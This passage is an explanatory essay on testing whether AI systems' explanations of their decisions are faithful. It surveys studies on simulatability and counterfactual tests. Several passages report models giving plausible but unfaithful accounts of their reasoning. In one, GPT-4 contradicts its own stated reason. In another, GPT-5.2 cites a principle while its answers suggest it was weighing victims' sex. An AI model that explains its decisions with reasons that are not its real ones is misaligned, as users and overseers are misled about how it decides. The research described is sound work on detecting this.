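Le Merrer and Trédan estimated p for a more realistic case. They trained 30 small neural networks on data about 1,000 German bank customers, keeping back 50 for testing. They then replaced each test customer's employment status, sex and marital status, age, and foreigner status with those of each of the other test customers in turn. Changing all four details reversed the network's decision 4.25% of the time, and changing only sex and marital status reversed it 0.27% of the time.

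By the formula, finding a conflict with 99% probability would take about 106 pairs in the first case and 1,700 in the second. The paper's figures are 160 and 2,555, which correspond to a probability of 99.9%. Either way, one customer could hardly do this alone. The provider can also block anyone who sends too many queries, and users rarely know which features a system has. Le Merrer and Trédan cite research that found up to 893 features in Facebook's advertising system.

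Finding no conflict doesn't show that the reasons are faithful. The method also misses a program that uses a permitted stand-in for the forbidden feature, as the bail model's summaries did when they left out race.

This argument applies only to false explanations that contain no mistakes a reader could catch. Some of the Eurovision paragraphs did contain such mistakes, because they mentioned music the program could not hear. The argument also doesn't show how often explanations are false in practice. Researchers have approached that question by testing whether explanations help people predict what a system will do.

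### Predicting what a system will do

A system is simulatable if people can predict its outputs. If Ann's reason were true, it would help her predict the decisions on other applicants. Instead it would lead her to expect Carl's refusal. The usual measure is

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran what they describe as the first human tests to isolate how much explanations help people predict a model's output. They tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted a neural network's outputs, saw explanations, and then predicted the same outputs again. The network either judged film reviews or guessed from personal records who earned more than $50,000. It was wrong in half of the cases, so students could not do well just by working out the right answer.

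Only two of the 20 reported comparisons showed a reliable gain. LIME, the attribution method from the husky experiment, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points. A method that showed the most similar known example raised accuracy by 9.5 points when students predicted the effect of altering an input. One such result in 20 would be expected by chance. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may also have helped. But most estimates had a margin of error of about 9 points or more, so the other methods may have helped too.

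The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, but these ratings barely predicted whether the explanation would help them. For film reviews, a one-point higher rating was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

An accurate explanation can still be little help with prediction. The network judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and one method gave "bittersweet" as a sufficient reason. Students then had to predict the network's judgment of a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The explanation gave them no basis for that prediction because it only covered sentences containing "bittersweet".

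### Predicting language models

People can test a language model's explanation by checking whether the model's answers to related questions are consistent with it. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, it should also say that penguins can fly. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked people to make such inferences and compared them with the model's answers.

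In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries rarely eat pork. It then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there. The explanation was factually sound, but it misled people about the model.

People's inferences were right about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. These figures exclude the roughly 40% of questions on which the explanation implied no answer. Nobody made predictions without the explanation, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. It did show that the test catches gross mismatches, since people's inferences were right only 38% of the time when the researchers made the models argue for answers they had not chosen.

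How plausible people found an explanation was almost unrelated to whether it led to correct inferences (a correlation of 0.01). The raters agreed moderately about plausibility (0.39), so noisy ratings can't fully account for the low correlation. Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations more informative.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, from February 2026, measured the gain on a much larger scale, but with language models making the predictions. Eighteen models answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five models, including some of the 18, then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, with and without seeing its explanation of the first answer. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions, and the questions in each pair differed in at most two details.

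*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The normalised gain is the share of errors that explanations remove, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of one third. Explanations from each of the 18 models helped on average, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%. The gain averaged 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

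Explanations can help on average even if some are very bad. For 15% of the smallest model's explanations, all five predictors were wrong, compared with 6% to 9% for the leading commercial models. Some of the predictors might have been wrong without the explanation too.

One of these cases closely resembles the loan example. GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Either answer looks principled by itself, but together they suggest the model was weighing the victims' sex. Random variation could explain a single reversal like this. But for the two models the researchers ran repeatedly, randomness accounted for less than half of the errors that remained after the explanations.

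### Does better prediction prove faithfulness?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes a test much like a placebo control. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer, so the substitute did not come from the model it was supposed to explain.

| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanations | Normalised gain, substitutes |
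|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| **Gemma 3** | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| **Qwen 3** | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| **Gemini 3** | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| **Claude 4.5** | 30.2% | 28.0% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better, which suggests that they contain some information an outsider lacks. But the substitutes produced roughly 90% of the gain, so an explanation can be very useful for prediction even if its writer knows nothing about the process it describes. The substitutes may have been partly right, since models trained on similar text probably give weight to similar facts, and this test can't distinguish a faithful account from a good guess.

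A predictor may also succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation's quality. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers on cases where the classifier was wrong half the time. On several datasets, a model that saw only a description of the task and the possible answers predicted over 70% of the outputs, which means it correctly predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations made little difference to the results.

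The researchers then replaced the possible answers with labels such as "Class_1". The most helpful explanation only revealed what a label meant, for example "surgeon". It beat every genuine method but gave no information about how the classifier decided. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* largely avoids these problems because it subtracts how well predictors do without explanations and shows them the original answer in both conditions.

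An explanation can be faithful even if it doesn't help people predict a model's outputs. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful but useless to a person. Simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's outputs from an explanation, therefore tests whether the explanation is informative to a particular audience. If an explanation improves people's predictions, that is some evidence that it is faithful, and the evidence is stronger if a substitute explanation improves them less.

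In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations improved predictions far more for language models than for people. People's accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, while that of two language models rose by about 15 and 31 points on average. The models apparently could decline to predict, so part of their gain may come from declining less often. Results from language models also can't replace tests on people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* doesn't provide such a test, because its main user study is the fact-checking experiment, in which people decided whether to use a verdict rather than predicting what the system would do next.

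### What users can try

Anyone who can rerun a system has less need to predict it, because they can change a detail and see what happens. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of test for language models. In one case, the names of two values led Google's Gemma 3 to misread a line of code. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the values were called "max" and "min", but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

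This worked better than looking inside the model. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help an AI system predict the effects of such changes any better than reading the conversation did. However, the tools could only observe, because one that could alter the model or its input could have been used to run the experiment directly.

A chatbot user can copy the method on a small scale, but one rerun isn't enough. If a model answers "yes" half the time whatever the details, one attempt at each version will give different answers half the time. Asking each version several times is a better test, with a new conversation each time so that earlier answers have no influence. If the model answers "yes" five times out of five to one version and never in five to the other, the difference is unlikely to be chance, which would produce such a split less than 1% of the time.

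A user can best test an explanation by changing a detail it leaves out and seeing whether the answer changes. Changing a stated reason reveals less, because the answer may stay the same if another reason was enough by itself. The user also has to think of the right detail to change. Karvonen and colleagues' system typically ran 5 to 15 experiments on each case, at a cost of $1 to $2.

Ann can't do this with her loan, because she can't honestly apply again as a 45-year-old. She can ask for a precise reason and compare it with other people's decisions. Organisations that investigate discrimination can also send matched applicants, as they do with bouncers. Le Merrer and Trédan also suggest that users pool their results, and mention researchers who used 43 accounts to study Uber's surge prices. Borrowers who did this would have to share details such as their savings and employment. If there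 were a million possible kinds of applicant, it would take about 14 million random applications to cover them all, so borrowers would also need to coordinate.
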